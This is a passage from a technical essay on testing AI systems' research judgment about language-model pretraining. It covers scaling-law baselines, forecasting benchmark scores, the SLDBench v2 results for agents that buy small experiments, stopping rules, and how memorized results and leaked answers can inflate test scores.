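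NCPL is the better baseline when the runs differ in their training settings. Zhang and colleagues report that its error is 20% to 40% lower than the Chinchilla law's. On the larger models in the table, the reduction is 20% against the law fitted separately to each optimizer and 49% on StepLaw. Part of the reduction arises because they fitted the Chinchilla law only to the best run at each combination of model size and token count, so the law forecasts well-tuned runs and is wrong about the badly tuned ones in the test. NCPL also has the advantage of taking the settings as input, but an AI system would have them too, so NCPL is the right baseline to compare it with.

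An evaluator can build it fairly easily, since the code and logs are public. But both projects trained transformers without mixture-of-experts layers, each on its own fixed data. Zhang and colleagues expect NCPL to fail on a new architecture or dataset unless it is first trained on runs of that kind. They also removed unstable and unfinished runs from the logs, so NCPL can't predict failures. On the runs furthest from its training data, its recommended learning rates tended to be too high, probably because small models tolerate higher ones.

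Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) point out in *(Mis)Fitting* that the equation, the training setup and the fitting method can each change a fitted scaling law and the conclusions drawn from it. A baseline curve fit will be unrealistically strong if the evaluator tries several fits after seeing the large run's result, and too weak if it is a single careless fit. A sensible choice is to settle the fitting code on one archive of runs and then apply it unchanged to another. Choshen and colleagues found that including intermediate checkpoints as well as final losses makes the fit more accurate, so the baseline should have them whenever the AI system does.

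### Forecasting benchmark scores

Benchmark scores are harder to forecast than loss because accuracy is a crude measure for small models. Delphi's models stay near chance below about 10^21 FLOPs, so their accuracies below that scale show almost no trend to extrapolate.

The usual solution is the two-step method that Magnusson and colleagues used on DataDecide, which predicts a loss first and then converts it into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) used it to forecast the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. Its "ladder" of small models ranged from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on one to ten times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens. The whole ladder used 1% of the two targets' combined compute. By the 6ND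 estimate, the targets used about 80 and 190 times the compute of the largest ladder run. The forecasts were within 2 points of the true accuracy on four of the eight benchmarks.

Marin's two-step forecasts for Delphi cover MMLU, the coding benchmark HumanEval and the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Marin's own small models provide little information about accuracy, so it fitted the S-shaped curve to a pool of models from other developers. The forecasts therefore depend on probability and accuracy being related in the same way in those models as in Delphi's. This may not be true if the other developers' models were trained on far more mathematics or code.

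The second step can also magnify errors from the first. If accuracy rises by 3 points for every 0.01 drop in loss, a 1% error in a predicted loss of 2.25 becomes an error of almost 7 points in predicted accuracy. On a flatter part of the curve, the same error in loss has little effect on the predicted accuracy.

Direct methods fit accuracy to compute without using the loss. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* fitted an S-shaped curve to overall scores on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU and got a mean error of 6 points for a tenfold extrapolation. The error grew with longer extrapolations, and the method needed models that had already made some progress on the benchmark. On DataDecide in 2025, the standard two-step fit was far more accurate than the two direct fits, although all the DataDecide models are small, so their scores are closer to chance.

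The case for direct prediction has since improved because newer methods use more than compute as input. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* argues that average loss discards useful information, since two models with the same average can still differ on the tokens that matter for a benchmark. It also argues that no single type of curve fits every benchmark. Its network predicts accuracy from the losses on individual tokens, and its lower forecast error also helped to rank competing runs. The 2025 latent-variable framework instead estimates a few underlying abilities from many benchmarks. The study found that most of the width of its prediction intervals came from real variation between models rather than uncertainty in the fit, so fitting the same model to more data would narrow them only a little.

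When a task's small runs are far below the target, a two-step fit is still the baseline to start with. If the small models already score well above chance, the evaluator should also include a direct fit and report both.

### Pre-registered forecasts

Pre-registering a forecast means publishing it before the run has produced its result. Nobody can then adjust the formula to match the answer or quietly drop a forecast that failed. Pre-registration also rules out leakage, because a result that doesn't exist yet can't be in any system's training data. Marin publishes its forecasts and then streams the training logs, so outsiders can check the result as it arrives.

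Each question requires a real training run. Marin's latest model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. Dial's schedule called for 768 Nvidia GB200 chips for about 80 days, or about 1.5 million chip-hours. The run started in August 2026 and finished on November 5. Even the 129-billion-parameter run took about a month.

With only four results, calibration is almost impossible to measure. If a forecaster's 80% intervals are perfectly calibrated, there is only a 41% chance that all four results will fall inside them. If the intervals contain the result just half the time, there is still a 6% chance.

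Pre-registered runs are also easier to forecast than most. Dial states that a forecast is meaningful only if the team launches an architecture it trusts to scale predictably, and that designs far from the previous ones would have needed a bigger advantage to make up for the lost evidence of stability. This is good engineering, but as a result the public record contains few of the unusual configurations that developers would most want advice on.

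Changes during a run also make a forecast harder to score. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), from Open Athena, the nonprofit that employs Marin's engineers, describes a forecast of the model's score on Paloma, a standard language modeling benchmark, based on runs 300 times smaller. Because the team planned to keep improving the model during training, it called the forecast a lower bound on performance. The team later updated the data mix and lengthened the context, the amount of text the model reads at once. If such a model does better than forecast, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from forecasting error and how much from the changes. A forecast for the last checkpoint before the first change would avoid this, as would a published rule for revising the forecast after each change.

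An evaluator doesn't have to pay for these runs. When Marin or another open project announces one, the evaluator can give the same small-scale results to several AI systems, publish the percentiles they predict beside the developer's forecast, and wait for the run to finish. This costs very little and gives each system one question whose answer it can't have seen. Finished runs can supply the hundreds of questions needed to measure skill, and the few new runs serve as a check. If a system beats the baselines on old runs but not on new ones, it may have remembered the old results.

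## Making the system pay for its small experiments

In a ranking or forecasting task, the evaluator picks the small runs and the system only interprets them. A developer has to do both, and good interpretation can't make up for uninformative runs, such as the repeats in the invented example, which only add confidence in the wrong recipe. An evaluator can test how well a system chooses runs by adding prices to replay. The system sees a catalogue of finished small runs and has to pay to see each result.

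### From given data to bought data

*SLDBench v2* reports that the first SLDBench gave agents all the results from eight sets of training experiments up front and asked for a formula that would predict larger runs. An agent called SLDAgent searched over both the formula and the fitting procedure, and its formulas extrapolated better than established laws derived by people.

*SLDBench v2* keeps this passive version and adds an active one, in which the agent starts with no results. Its catalogue U lists every experiment on sale with its settings, its group (such as the architecture) and its price cᵢ, usually in training FLOPs. The agent buys a batch, sees the outcomes, and either buys more or stops and submits a formula. If S is the set of experiments it bought, the share of the full cost it spent is

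ρ = (Σ cᵢ over S)/(Σ cᵢ over U)

The accuracy score covers hidden runs, most of them much more expensive than a typical experiment on sale:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)²/Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a recorded outcome, ŷ is the agent's prediction and ȳ is the average outcome of the hidden runs. A perfect formula scores 1, predicting the average every time scores 0, and doing worse than that gives a negative score. The agent has an hour and no network access. Its instructions set no budget, but it is told that its spending will appear next to its accuracy.

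Replay is older than language-model agents. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of automated methods for designing neural networks, describes NAS-Bench-101, a table of recorded accuracies for 423,624 network designs. Researchers can use such a table to simulate many searches on an ordinary CPU.

*SLDBench v2* collected 127 scenarios from public papers, code repositories and training logs. It kept the 60 that had at least 40 experiments for sale and a highest price at least 20 times the lowest, so that choosing what to buy involves a real trade-off. It then fitted a standard power law to each scenario's full catalogue of experiments and kept the 30 scenarios where R² was at most 0.8. These tasks include runs from Gemstones and StepLaw, as well as some on machine translation and protein models. Twelve of the tasks come from a single collection, so the benchmark contains less independent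 evidence than 30 tasks would suggest.

### A purchase that went wrong

Task T22 concerns models that connect images with text. It covers 11 architectures, each trained with two objectives, making 22 groups. The agent has to predict how badly each model does at segmentation (labeling every pixel of an image) after training on D samples. It can choose from 173 runs in the catalogue, and the largest took 15,006 times as much compute as the smallest. None of these used more than 0.64 billion samples, while the 58 hidden runs used between 0.64 and 3.07 billion.

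A natural formula for each group g is

error = E_g + A_g·D^(−a_g)

This formula has three unknowns per group, and long, compute-intensive runs give the best estimates of the exponent a_g. The agent can choose a few low-compute runs in every group, or a full series in a few groups in the hope that the exponent is the same in all of them.

DeepSeek V4 Pro tried the second approach. It bought all eight runs in each of four cheap groups and settled on an exponent of 0.05 for all 22 groups. In 14 other groups it bought only two runs, at 1.28 and 3.07 million samples. Two runs can't test an exponent, because for any exponent, some values of E_g and A_g fit both runs exactly. With an exponent of 0.05, the formula predicts that the error will fall 6.5 times as much between 3.07 million and 3.07 billion samples as it fell between the two runs. With an exponent of 0.3, it predicts a fall only 2.9 times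 as large.

The agent used 78 runs, which took 4.4% of the full compute, and scored an R² of −10.8, so its squared error was almost 12 times that of predicting the average. The 14 groups with two runs each accounted for 96% of that error. A few longer runs in those groups could have shown whether the exponent carried over.

### What the agents lost by buying

Eight systems each attempted every task three times in each version. The last column counts runs that produced no score or did no better than predicting the average.

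| System | Median R², data given | Median R², data bought | Median share of full cost | Failed runs, data bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.751 | 0.570 | 4.0% | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.742 | 0.555 | 17.8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.728 | 0.540 | 21.5% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.728 | 0.514 | 35.2% | 29% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 0.746 | 0.398 | 5.4% | 34% |
| Hy4-Preview | 0.737 | 0.350 | 3.4% | 40% |
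| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.753 | 0.255 | 7.8% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.723 | 0.235 | 17.6% | 36% |

The systems' scores are almost tied when they get all the data and far apart when they have to buy it. The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of only 0.21, but this is weak evidence that reading data and choosing data are separate skills, because the order of nearly tied systems is mostly chance. The drop in scores is better evidence, since every system did worse when buying data and the share of failed runs across all systems rose from 11% to 32%.

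In 67 runs, the agent bought the whole catalogue, and the median difference in score between these runs and the matching passive ones was near zero. The agents chose when to buy everything, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the lower scores in the other runs came from what the agents bought and not from having to work in rounds.

Spending more did not reliably help. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest median while spending 4% of the full cost, whereas Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each spent about 18% and scored 0.555 and 0.235. Results also varied so much between attempts that the order of the top four means little. Depending on the system, R² changed sign across the three attempts on 20% to 47% of tasks. If we count only the best of three attempts at each task, DeepSeek V4 Pro's median is 0.758 with bought data and 0.755 with all the data. It could therefore make good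 purchases, but a developer couldn't have known in advance which attempt to trust.

All eight systems tended to start with cheap experiments and move to more expensive ones, which sometimes left gaps in the conditions they covered. In one task about batch size and learning rate, Hy4-Preview bought 51 results but none for two combinations that appeared in the hidden runs, and it scored −83. Covering every condition was not enough for a high score, however. GPT-5.6 Sol left such gaps in only 3% of its runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 47%, but Opus had a slightly higher median score for about a ninth of the cost.

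### Buying rules the agents should beat

*SLDBench v2* also tests four mechanical buying rules that ignore the results. One buys the cheapest experiments first, and another buys at random. A third cycles through the groups, buying the cheapest remaining experiment in each. The fourth, the price-spread rule, also cycles through the groups, but buys the cheapest and most expensive experiments in each before filling in the middle. All four then fit the same standard power law to the results. The table gives their median R² at three budgets.

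| Rule | 2% of full cost | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest first | −0.811 | 0.065 | 0.272 |
| Random | −0.082 | 0.085 | 0.360 |
| Cheapest in each group | −1.456 | −0.044 | 0.138 |
| Price spread | −0.005 | 0.027 | 0.323 |

Every agent system's median beats all four rules at a similar cost. The same power law fitted to the whole catalogue scores 0.455. Half of the systems (Qwen3.8 Flash, Hy4-Preview, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash) fell below that score, though they spent far less.

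The agents beat the rules, but this doesn't show that they chose their experiments well, because they could also write their own formulas, while the rules had to use one that the builders already knew did badly on these tasks. An evaluator could separate the choice of experiments from the fitting by fitting the same fixed formula to both sets of experiments. The evaluator could also give the agent the experiments that a rule chose and see whether it does better with those than with its own. Neither test needs any new training.

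The rules can be compared fairly because they share a formula. Choosing the experiments in each group that used the least compute was the worst approach at all three budgets, even though it covers the groups quickly. These experiments tend to be at similar small scales, so they provide little information about how results change with scale.

*Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger baseline. Its method, SL², needs someone to supply the form of the law. After each purchase, it refits the law from many starting points and keeps several plausible fits. It then estimates how much each remaining experiment would reduce uncertainty about the large runs, and divides that by the experiment's price raised to the power 0.4. The uncertainty includes the margin of error around each fit and the disagreement between fits. In T22, SL² would favor a longer run whose result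 depends on whether the exponent is 0.05 or 0.3.

Li and colleagues tested SL² on eight tasks, using 10% of the budget needed to run every experiment on six of them and 50% on the other two, where experiments differ less in the budget they need. Its average R² was 0.79, compared with 0.71 for a fit to all the data. Fitting only the half of the experiments that needed the least budget gave 0.32, and fitting only the other half gave 0.61. Extra data can make a forecast worse when the scaling law has slightly the wrong form, because the fit shifts to match small runs that follow a different trend from the large ones, so an evaluator shouldn't treat the score with all the data as an upper limit. An older method that considers only the single best fit averaged 0.77, so most of the benefit seems to come from choosing experiments to predict the large runs, not from tracking several fits.

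SL² becomes less reliable when the supplied law is badly wrong, so an agent should have the advantage there. A fair test would let SL² choose experiments using the agent's formula. If SL² then gets better predictions than the agent does with the same budget, the agent is good at writing formulas but not at choosing experiments.

### Capping the budget or testing when to stop

Without a cap on spending for small experiments, a test also covers the system's decision about when to stop, but the scores are harder to compare. In *SLDBench v2*, the same system's spending varied more than a thousandfold from run to run.

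Most other tests set a cap. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) uses records of more than a million GPU hours and gives an agent a budget of one to five for choosing a training configuration. Wen and Liu (2026), in *Autonomous Science Bench*, replay published laboratory experiments and fix both the number of rounds and the size of each batch. In one task, the agent orders four batches of 96 from a pool of 20,000 enzyme designs. Fixed limits make agents easy to compare, but they give no credit to an agent that would have wisely stopped after two batches. An evaluator can compare agents and also test whether they know when to stop by running each task at two or three caps and once without any.

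In *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025) propose stopping once no remaining experiment has an expected improvement worth the price of its compute. They prove that, if the method for choosing experiments matches the rule, it does at least as well on average as stopping after the first experiment. This is a weak guarantee, but many other combinations of stopping rule and selection method fell short of it in their tests. On recorded tuning experiments for 35 datasets, their rule ranked in the top three of seven on 21 to 28 datasets, depending on the price of compute and how they chose experiments. Simpler rules, such as stopping after five experiments without progress, did better on two of three image datasets.

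Language-model agents may make this decision poorly. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) reports that agents, including those trained for the task with reinforcement learning, failed to explore optimally even in simple settings where gathering information carried a penalty.

### One score or two

Xie and colleagues combine the quality of the final choice and the money spent into one number:

cost-adjusted regret = regret + λ × total cost

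λ is an exchange rate. If a developer would spend 1,000 seconds of computing to gain 0.01 in accuracy, λ is 0.00001 per second. *SLDBench v2* deliberately avoids such a rate because any fixed number would reflect one practitioner's preferences.

For a scaling decision, the rate can be set less arbitrarily, because a developer can often make up for a worse recipe with more compute. In the invented choice between filtered educational text and broader web text, the filtered recipe would need a model 1.32 times the target size, and so 1.75 times the compute, to match the broad recipe's loss at the target scale. Choosing the filtered recipe by mistake therefore wastes about 75% of the large run's compute, as much as 3,060 of the smallest runs use. Spending the compute of 40 of those small runs on further experiments is worthwhile if it raises the chance of choosing correctly by more than 40/3,060,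 or 1.3 percentage points.

This differs from the stopping rule above because in hyperparameter tuning, each experiment is a candidate for the final choice. Nobody will deploy the 150-million-parameter model, so a small run is worthwhile only if its result could change which recipe the developer scales up.

Converting regret into compute relies on the chosen recipe's loss curve beyond the target scale, which the archive doesn't record. The conversion also fails when the better recipe's loss is below the lowest loss the chosen recipe can reach, because no amount of compute would then close the gap. An evaluator should report regret and the compute used on small experiments separately, and add the combined score with its conversion rate stated.

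### Experiments nobody ran

An agent can request results only for runs in the catalogue. If its best idea is a data mixture that nobody has trained a model on, replaying finished runs can't reveal the result, and the agent has to settle for something more conventional. The test may therefore underrate systems with original ideas.

One remedy is a simulator fitted to the recorded runs. In *Data Mixture Optimization*, Yen, Siah and colleagues (2025) trained 472 models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters on random mixtures of five data sources. They fitted a small network to predict the loss and benchmark scores for any mixture, model size and number of training steps. In this simulator, a simple search that used small runs found the best mixture at least 2.6 times as fast as methods that used only runs at the target size.

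The simulator had an R² of at least 0.95 on 50 held-out runs, but those runs spanned different model sizes. A high R² across sizes doesn't guarantee that the simulator ranks two similar mixtures correctly, and a smooth fit could hide a real rank reversal or produce a false one.

With enough data, a simulator can be more accurate than the records it is fitted to. *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks* (2020) notes that a table stores only a few noisy results per design, while a fitted model can also learn from similar designs. On NAS-Bench-101, the model became more accurate than the table once it was trained on about 21,500 designs. No public archive of pretraining runs has anywhere near that many recipes.

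Wen and Liu use replay for five of their six tasks and a simulator for the sixth, and they plan to add a real laboratory. A scaling test could also combine replay with real experiments, by running some of its smallest ones on request. At 40% of peak speed, the 150-million-parameter run in the invented example would take one H100 about two hours, so an evaluator could train a few missing small models and still use the recorded large runs as the answers. The agent could then request more evidence, but the test couldn't offer it new recipes to choose from, because those would need new large runs.

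### Scoring the choice of recipe

*SLDBench v2* scores only the fitted scaling law, not the choice between recipes. *AutoLLMResearch* scores the choice of configuration by regret, but its budget of one to five doesn't reflect how much more compute a large experiment takes than a small one.

A test on the DataDecide archive from Magnusson and colleagues could combine regret with realistic prices. It could work like this:

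1. Draw five recipes at random and put their small runs on sale, priced as a percentage of one 1-billion-parameter run. A run costs about 0.03% at 19 million parameters, 0.28% at 57 million and 2% at 152 million.
2. Charge once for each training run and include its earlier checkpoints, which a developer would get for free. *SLDBench v2* doesn't deduct computation that checkpoints share, so its prices can count the same training twice.
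3. Let the system buy in rounds, up to 10% of the cost of a large run, and stop whenever it likes.
4. Ask which recipe to scale up, and for a forecast of each recipe's accuracy at 1 billion parameters.
5. Score the regret and the spending, then repeat the test with all the small runs revealed and with none.

The simplest baseline trains all five recipes at 152 million parameters and picks the leader, which uses 9.8% of the compute of a large run. A better baseline trains all five at 57 million parameters and only the best two at 152 million, which uses 5.3%. It makes the same choice as the first unless the leader at 152 million parameters ranked third or lower at 57 million. An agent that uses 9% and picks no better than the second baseline has wasted compute, even if its accuracy looks good.

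The forecasts in step 4 guard against lucky picks, since a random guess among five recipes is right 20% of the time. Wen and Liu similarly require their agents both to find good designs and to submit a model that ranks designs they never measured. In a task on biological sensors, a fixed rule that ignored its own measurements found enough good designs to pass the first requirement but failed the second.

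## Keeping the answers hidden

Every public archive of training runs includes the results, and an AI system may already have learned them, so it can appear to have good judgment when it is only remembering. This leakage is the main threat to any test built on past runs. Asking more questions from the same archive doesn't help, because leakage biases the score upward instead of adding random noise. Researchers who test language models on past world events have the same problem, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes many of the ways it arises. Most of the remedies also work for training runs, but nearly all of them have drawbacks.

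### How memory hides in a score

Suppose a model remembers the answers to 20% of the questions in a ranking task and gets 75% of the rest right. Its decision accuracy is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 80%, which is also the accuracy on DataDecide of simply picking whichever configuration did better at small scale. The evaluator would conclude that the model's judgment is as good as this rule, when it is worse (75% against 80%). If its judgment were as good as the rule, the model would score 84% and appear to make a fifth fewer mistakes than the rule.

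This would show up on questions whose answers came out after the model's training data ended. On those, the model scores 75%, while the rule, which can't have memorized any answers, still scores 80%. If the rule's accuracy drops too, the new questions are just harder.

A test can reliably detect a difference of about 2.8 standard errors, the threshold used in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026). Detecting a 5-point gap therefore requires a standard error of at most 1.8 points. A model that is right 75% of the time has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/n) on n independent questions, so the evaluator needs about 590 questions. All three models in the table score 80% on the old questions.

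| Answers remembered | Accuracy on the rest, and on new questions | New questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77.8% | 2,700 |
| 20% | 75% | 590 |
| 50% | 60% | 47 |

These figures assume the rule's 80% is known. If the evaluator scores both the model and the rule on the new questions, the figure of 590 becomes about 460 if the two disagree on 15% of questions and about 780 if they disagree on 25%.

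Ranking questions also share recipes, which increases the standard error further. With 300 pairs from 25 recipes, it could be about 4.5 points, as calculated earlier for DataDecide. Detecting a 5-point gap would then take about seven new archives of that size, or 175 new recipes. A small set of new questions can therefore reveal heavy memorization, but not the 20% in this example.

### Papers and model cards in the training data

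The most direct way for a model to learn the answers is from the published results. DataDecide came out in 2025, and Zhang and Stadie list a training cutoff, the date when a model's training data end, of January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7. DataDecide therefore contains no unseen questions for a model that recent.

Stated cutoffs are also unreliable. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. It responded that it had no information about later events, but when they told it its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. The date may have been a guess, because newspapers had already discussed the visit. Some developers' cutoffs cover only pretraining, so fine-tuning can add later information. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff, or using only questions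 dated after the model's release. Either choice leaves the fewest questions for the newest models, which evaluators most want to test.

The standard check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, but a drop in score doesn't prove leakage. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions about world events that were resolved after the models' cutoffs. Four of the five still did better on the earlier of these questions, because models know more about the period close to their cutoff. They prove that scores alone can't separate this legitimate advantage from memorized answers.

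One of their solutions is to look for a jump in accuracy at the cutoff. That requires a steady stream of dated questions, but the answers in an archive such as DataDecide all come out together. The other is to compare the model with a control model whose training data end before any of the answers appeared. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a Brier score of 0.136 on questions resolved in late 2024, while GPT-5.1, which has an earlier cutoff, had 0.204. The two were much closer on questions that neither could have seen, so GPT-5.1 wasn't simply the worse forecaster.

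For DataDecide, the control would be a model with a training cutoff before 2025, which would probably be weaker than the model under test. A weak control can make an uncontaminated model look contaminated. When Zhang and Stadie replaced a well-matched control with the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, their estimate of leakage rose.

Asking the model to recall the source takes fewer resources. The evaluator gives it the names of the recipes, without any small-run results, and asks for the published score to one decimal place. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) uses a similar probe for economic data, giving a model only a date and asking about the outcome. It points out that a model's guesses may not be random even if it hasn't seen the outcome. A model might guess from its name that DCLM-Baseline is a good recipe, so asking for the exact score is more informative than asking for the winner.

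*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses another probe, which lets a model keep writing after it has answered and checks whether the output contains other items from the same test set. An evaluator could similarly show a model the first few rows of a results table and see whether it reproduces the rest. The evaluator can then drop any questions the model recognizes, but this removes the best-known recipes first and makes the test less representative.

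A model can pass these probes and still benefit from a vague memory. Suppose that without any memory of the result, it would give the actual winner a 50% chance, for a Brier score of 0.25. If a faint memory raises that to 75%, the score falls to 0.0625, and the model gets three-quarters of the improvement that knowing the answer would give. Zhang and Stadie measured the effect directly by training two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, with the outcomes removed for one copy. Seeing an outcome in one document improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and seeing it in 16 documents improved it by about 0.04.

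Two easy remedies don't work well. The first is to tell the model to ignore anything it learned after a certain date. When Li and colleagues tried this with nine models, 52% of the gap between old and new questions remained. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned later events, so reading it can't rule out leakage. The second is to reword the questions. *LeakScale* (2026) exposed models to benchmark items during training and found that the effect carried over to reworded items.

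### Web search during the test

An agent with web access can look up the result, and search engines' date filters don't reliably prevent this. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the filters on 393 forecasting questions, searching for pages from before each question opened and retrieving about 100 pages per question. For 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page directly revealed the answer. On 93 questions with such a page, a model's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.24 when it read only pages without leaks and 0.11 when it read the pages with strong leaks.

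Many of the leaks came from old pages that were later updated, or from links to newer articles beside an old one. A model card edited after a run finishes would leak in the same way.

Filtering search results helps, but not enough. *OracleProto* (2026) audited 10,000 results that had passed its filter and found that 1.37% still revealed later facts. If these leaks were spread at random, 75% of questions with 100 results each would have at least one, though not every leak gives away the answer. An evaluator who allows search should at least check the saved results afterward. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) did this and flagged 14 of the 76 questions that used web search.

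The stronger remedy is to turn off the network and keep the outcomes out of the agent's reach. In *SLDBench v2*, only a separate scoring container (an isolated software environment) has the large-run results, and the agent gets small-run results only through a tool that records each purchase. This setup takes little work, but it can't remove what the model learned in training.

Without network access, the agent also can't read the literature as a developer would. The evaluator can supply a fixed collection of papers published before the runs, with a simple keyword search. A modern search engine would be riskier, even if limited to old pages, because it ranks them using later knowledge. Paleka and colleagues searched for pages about Wuhan from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured its Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Banning search may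 not reduce accuracy much, since tools did little to improve forecasts in tests by Zhao and colleagues.

### Descriptions that give away the result

A question can reveal its own answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. This was a reasonable forecasting question in 2021. But a forecaster who knows the test is taking place in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because nobody could have confirmed a yes before 2026.

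Records of past training runs can also reveal the answer. If a question mentions that a developer stopped one run early and extended the other, the system can infer which one looked better. The evaluator should therefore show only settings that were fixed before the run began, and describe every candidate in the same format. This removes some detail and requires a lot of checking. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) had a language model summarize research ideas without their results, names or dates, then checked the test set by hand. About 8% of the summaries were inaccurate and another 4% were incomplete.

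Even a clean description can contain surface cues that happen to correlate with winning. One way to check for them is to train a simple text classifier on the descriptions alone. Paleka and colleagues found that weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of one set of forecasting questions that a model had generated from news articles.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, went further in checking a system that predicts which of two research ideas will work better. They started with three biases that people might have:

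- **Newer ideas.** They compared accuracy on pairs where the newer idea won with accuracy on pairs where the older one won, and found little difference.
- **Longer descriptions.** The same comparison for length showed a slight bias toward longer descriptions.
- **Famous labs.** They added the names of famous labs to the descriptions of the losing ideas. The system's accuracy held up.

They then had a language model look for other cues. It compared ideas that the system preferred with ideas that it rejected, five pairs at a time, and suggested how the two groups differed. After 500 rounds, they kept the 289 suggestions that described the winner in between 25% and 75% of the test pairs. A system that relied entirely on one of these cues would be right on every pair where the winner had the cue and wrong on every other pair. On average, the system they tested was right on 81.3% of the pairs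 where the winner had the cue and 68.5% of the others.

Wen and colleagues flagged 34 of the cues as possible problems because accuracy in the second group was below 62%. These included a preference for more complex and more specialized ideas. The system doesn't depend on any single cue, but the 13-point average gap suggests that it relies somewhat on some of them. That isn't necessarily a fault, because complex ideas may work better on average. The tests also can't rule out that the system relies on a combination of cues, or on one that a language model wouldn't suggest.

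An evaluator could run the same tests on training recipes, with cues such as the amount of filtering, the age of the data or the developer's reputation. These tests need no new training runs, but each one splits the test set, so a small archive can support only a few.

### Runs that share a history

Leakage can also come from the examples used to train or prompt a predictor. Two runs may start from the same checkpoint, or belong to a sweep that changes only the learning rate, so the result of one is strong evidence about the result of the other. Zhao and colleagues retrained NCPL, which predicts a run's final loss from its configuration, on their own collection of runs. Its skill was 0.79 when the training data included other runs from the test run's sweep and 0.28 when it didn't.

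The remedy is to divide the archive by family, so that related runs never appear in both the training and test sets, but finding every relationship is hard. Zhao and colleagues kept runs that resume or branch from one another in the same set, yet they still found 22 training records with links to test runs. Removing those records and retraining changed the skill of their small model by at most 0.022 on the pretraining and fine-tuning tests.

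Ranking tasks need even more care, because the pairs overlap. If a predictor has learned from other pairs that A beats B and B beats C, it can infer that A beats C. The evaluator therefore has to split DataDecide by recipe instead of by pair. Holding out five of the 25 recipes leaves 190 pairs for training and only ten for testing. The other 100 pairs contain one recipe from each group, so they have to be dropped. Holding out whole families of recipes would leave even fewer pairs. It would also remove evidence that a developer would have, since developers usually know how earlier runs in the same sweep turned out.

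Once the division is settled, the evaluator can freeze it with a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Editing the file changes the hash, so others can check that nobody later removed awkward questions. Zhao and colleagues froze their main test sets this way before testing any model. Hashing takes little effort, but it doesn't hide the answers, and correcting a mistake in the test set means issuing a new version.

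### Hindsight about which methods won

A model may know the answer even if the run itself was not in its training data. Asked whether Gopher or Chinchilla better divided the same compute between model size and training data, any recent model will pick Chinchilla, because hundreds of later papers treat the matter as settled. Zhang and Stadie call this kind of leakage indirect because the question itself doesn't have to appear in the training data.

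It is debatable whether knowing which methods later became standard should count as leakage. A developer deciding what to train today wants a system that knows everything the field has learned. But success on settled questions is weak evidence that the system can judge open ones. To check for hindsight, an evaluator can remove the small-run results and see how well the system does from the descriptions alone. It also helps to score separately the pairs where the method that later became standard lost.

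Renaming corpora and methods hides some of this knowledge. For example, an evaluator could change Falcon RefinedWeb and Dolma 1.7 in the earlier sample ranking question to Corpus A and Corpus B. But an expert would then lose legitimate information, such as where the text came from and how the developers filtered it.

*Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of loss in finance. A model predicted credit downgrades from transcripts of company earnings calls, all dated after the model's cutoff so that it couldn't have remembered the outcomes. Its predictions were worse when placeholders replaced the names and numbers. For example, a layoff of 10,000 people may mean trouble at a struggling retailer but good cost control at a profitable technology company, and masking makes the two look identical. The paper also cites evidence that models can often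 identify masked text from its context. The sample question would have this problem too, since a model could identify DataDecide from a batch size of 704 and a learning rate of 0.0021, even with all names removed.

It is better to replace the name of each training corpus with a description of its contents than with another real name. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) replaces real names with other real names, which keeps more of the text intact, but calling a web crawl Wikipedia would give the system false information. It is also better to round the settings where this doesn't affect the answer.

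Renaming can lower accuracy both by making it harder for the model to recall results and by removing information an expert could use. To estimate how much of the drop comes from memory, an evaluator can ask each question with and without the original names, for runs from before and after the model's training cutoff. Suppose renaming lowers accuracy by 9 points on the older runs and by 4 points on the newer ones. If names are equally informative in both periods, 4 of the 9 points reflect expertise the model could not apply without the names, and the other 5 probably reflect memory.

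### Where to get answers that no model has seen

Using unpublished outcomes avoids most of these problems. An evaluator can take them from a lab's private logs, train new runs, or collect forecasts before a public run ends.

| Source | Main advantage | Main cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private lab logs | Many runs, some at large scale | The lab's permission and secrecy | The lab's own models may have learned the results |
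| Newly trained runs | The evaluator chooses the candidates, including likely losers | Compute | Small target scale |
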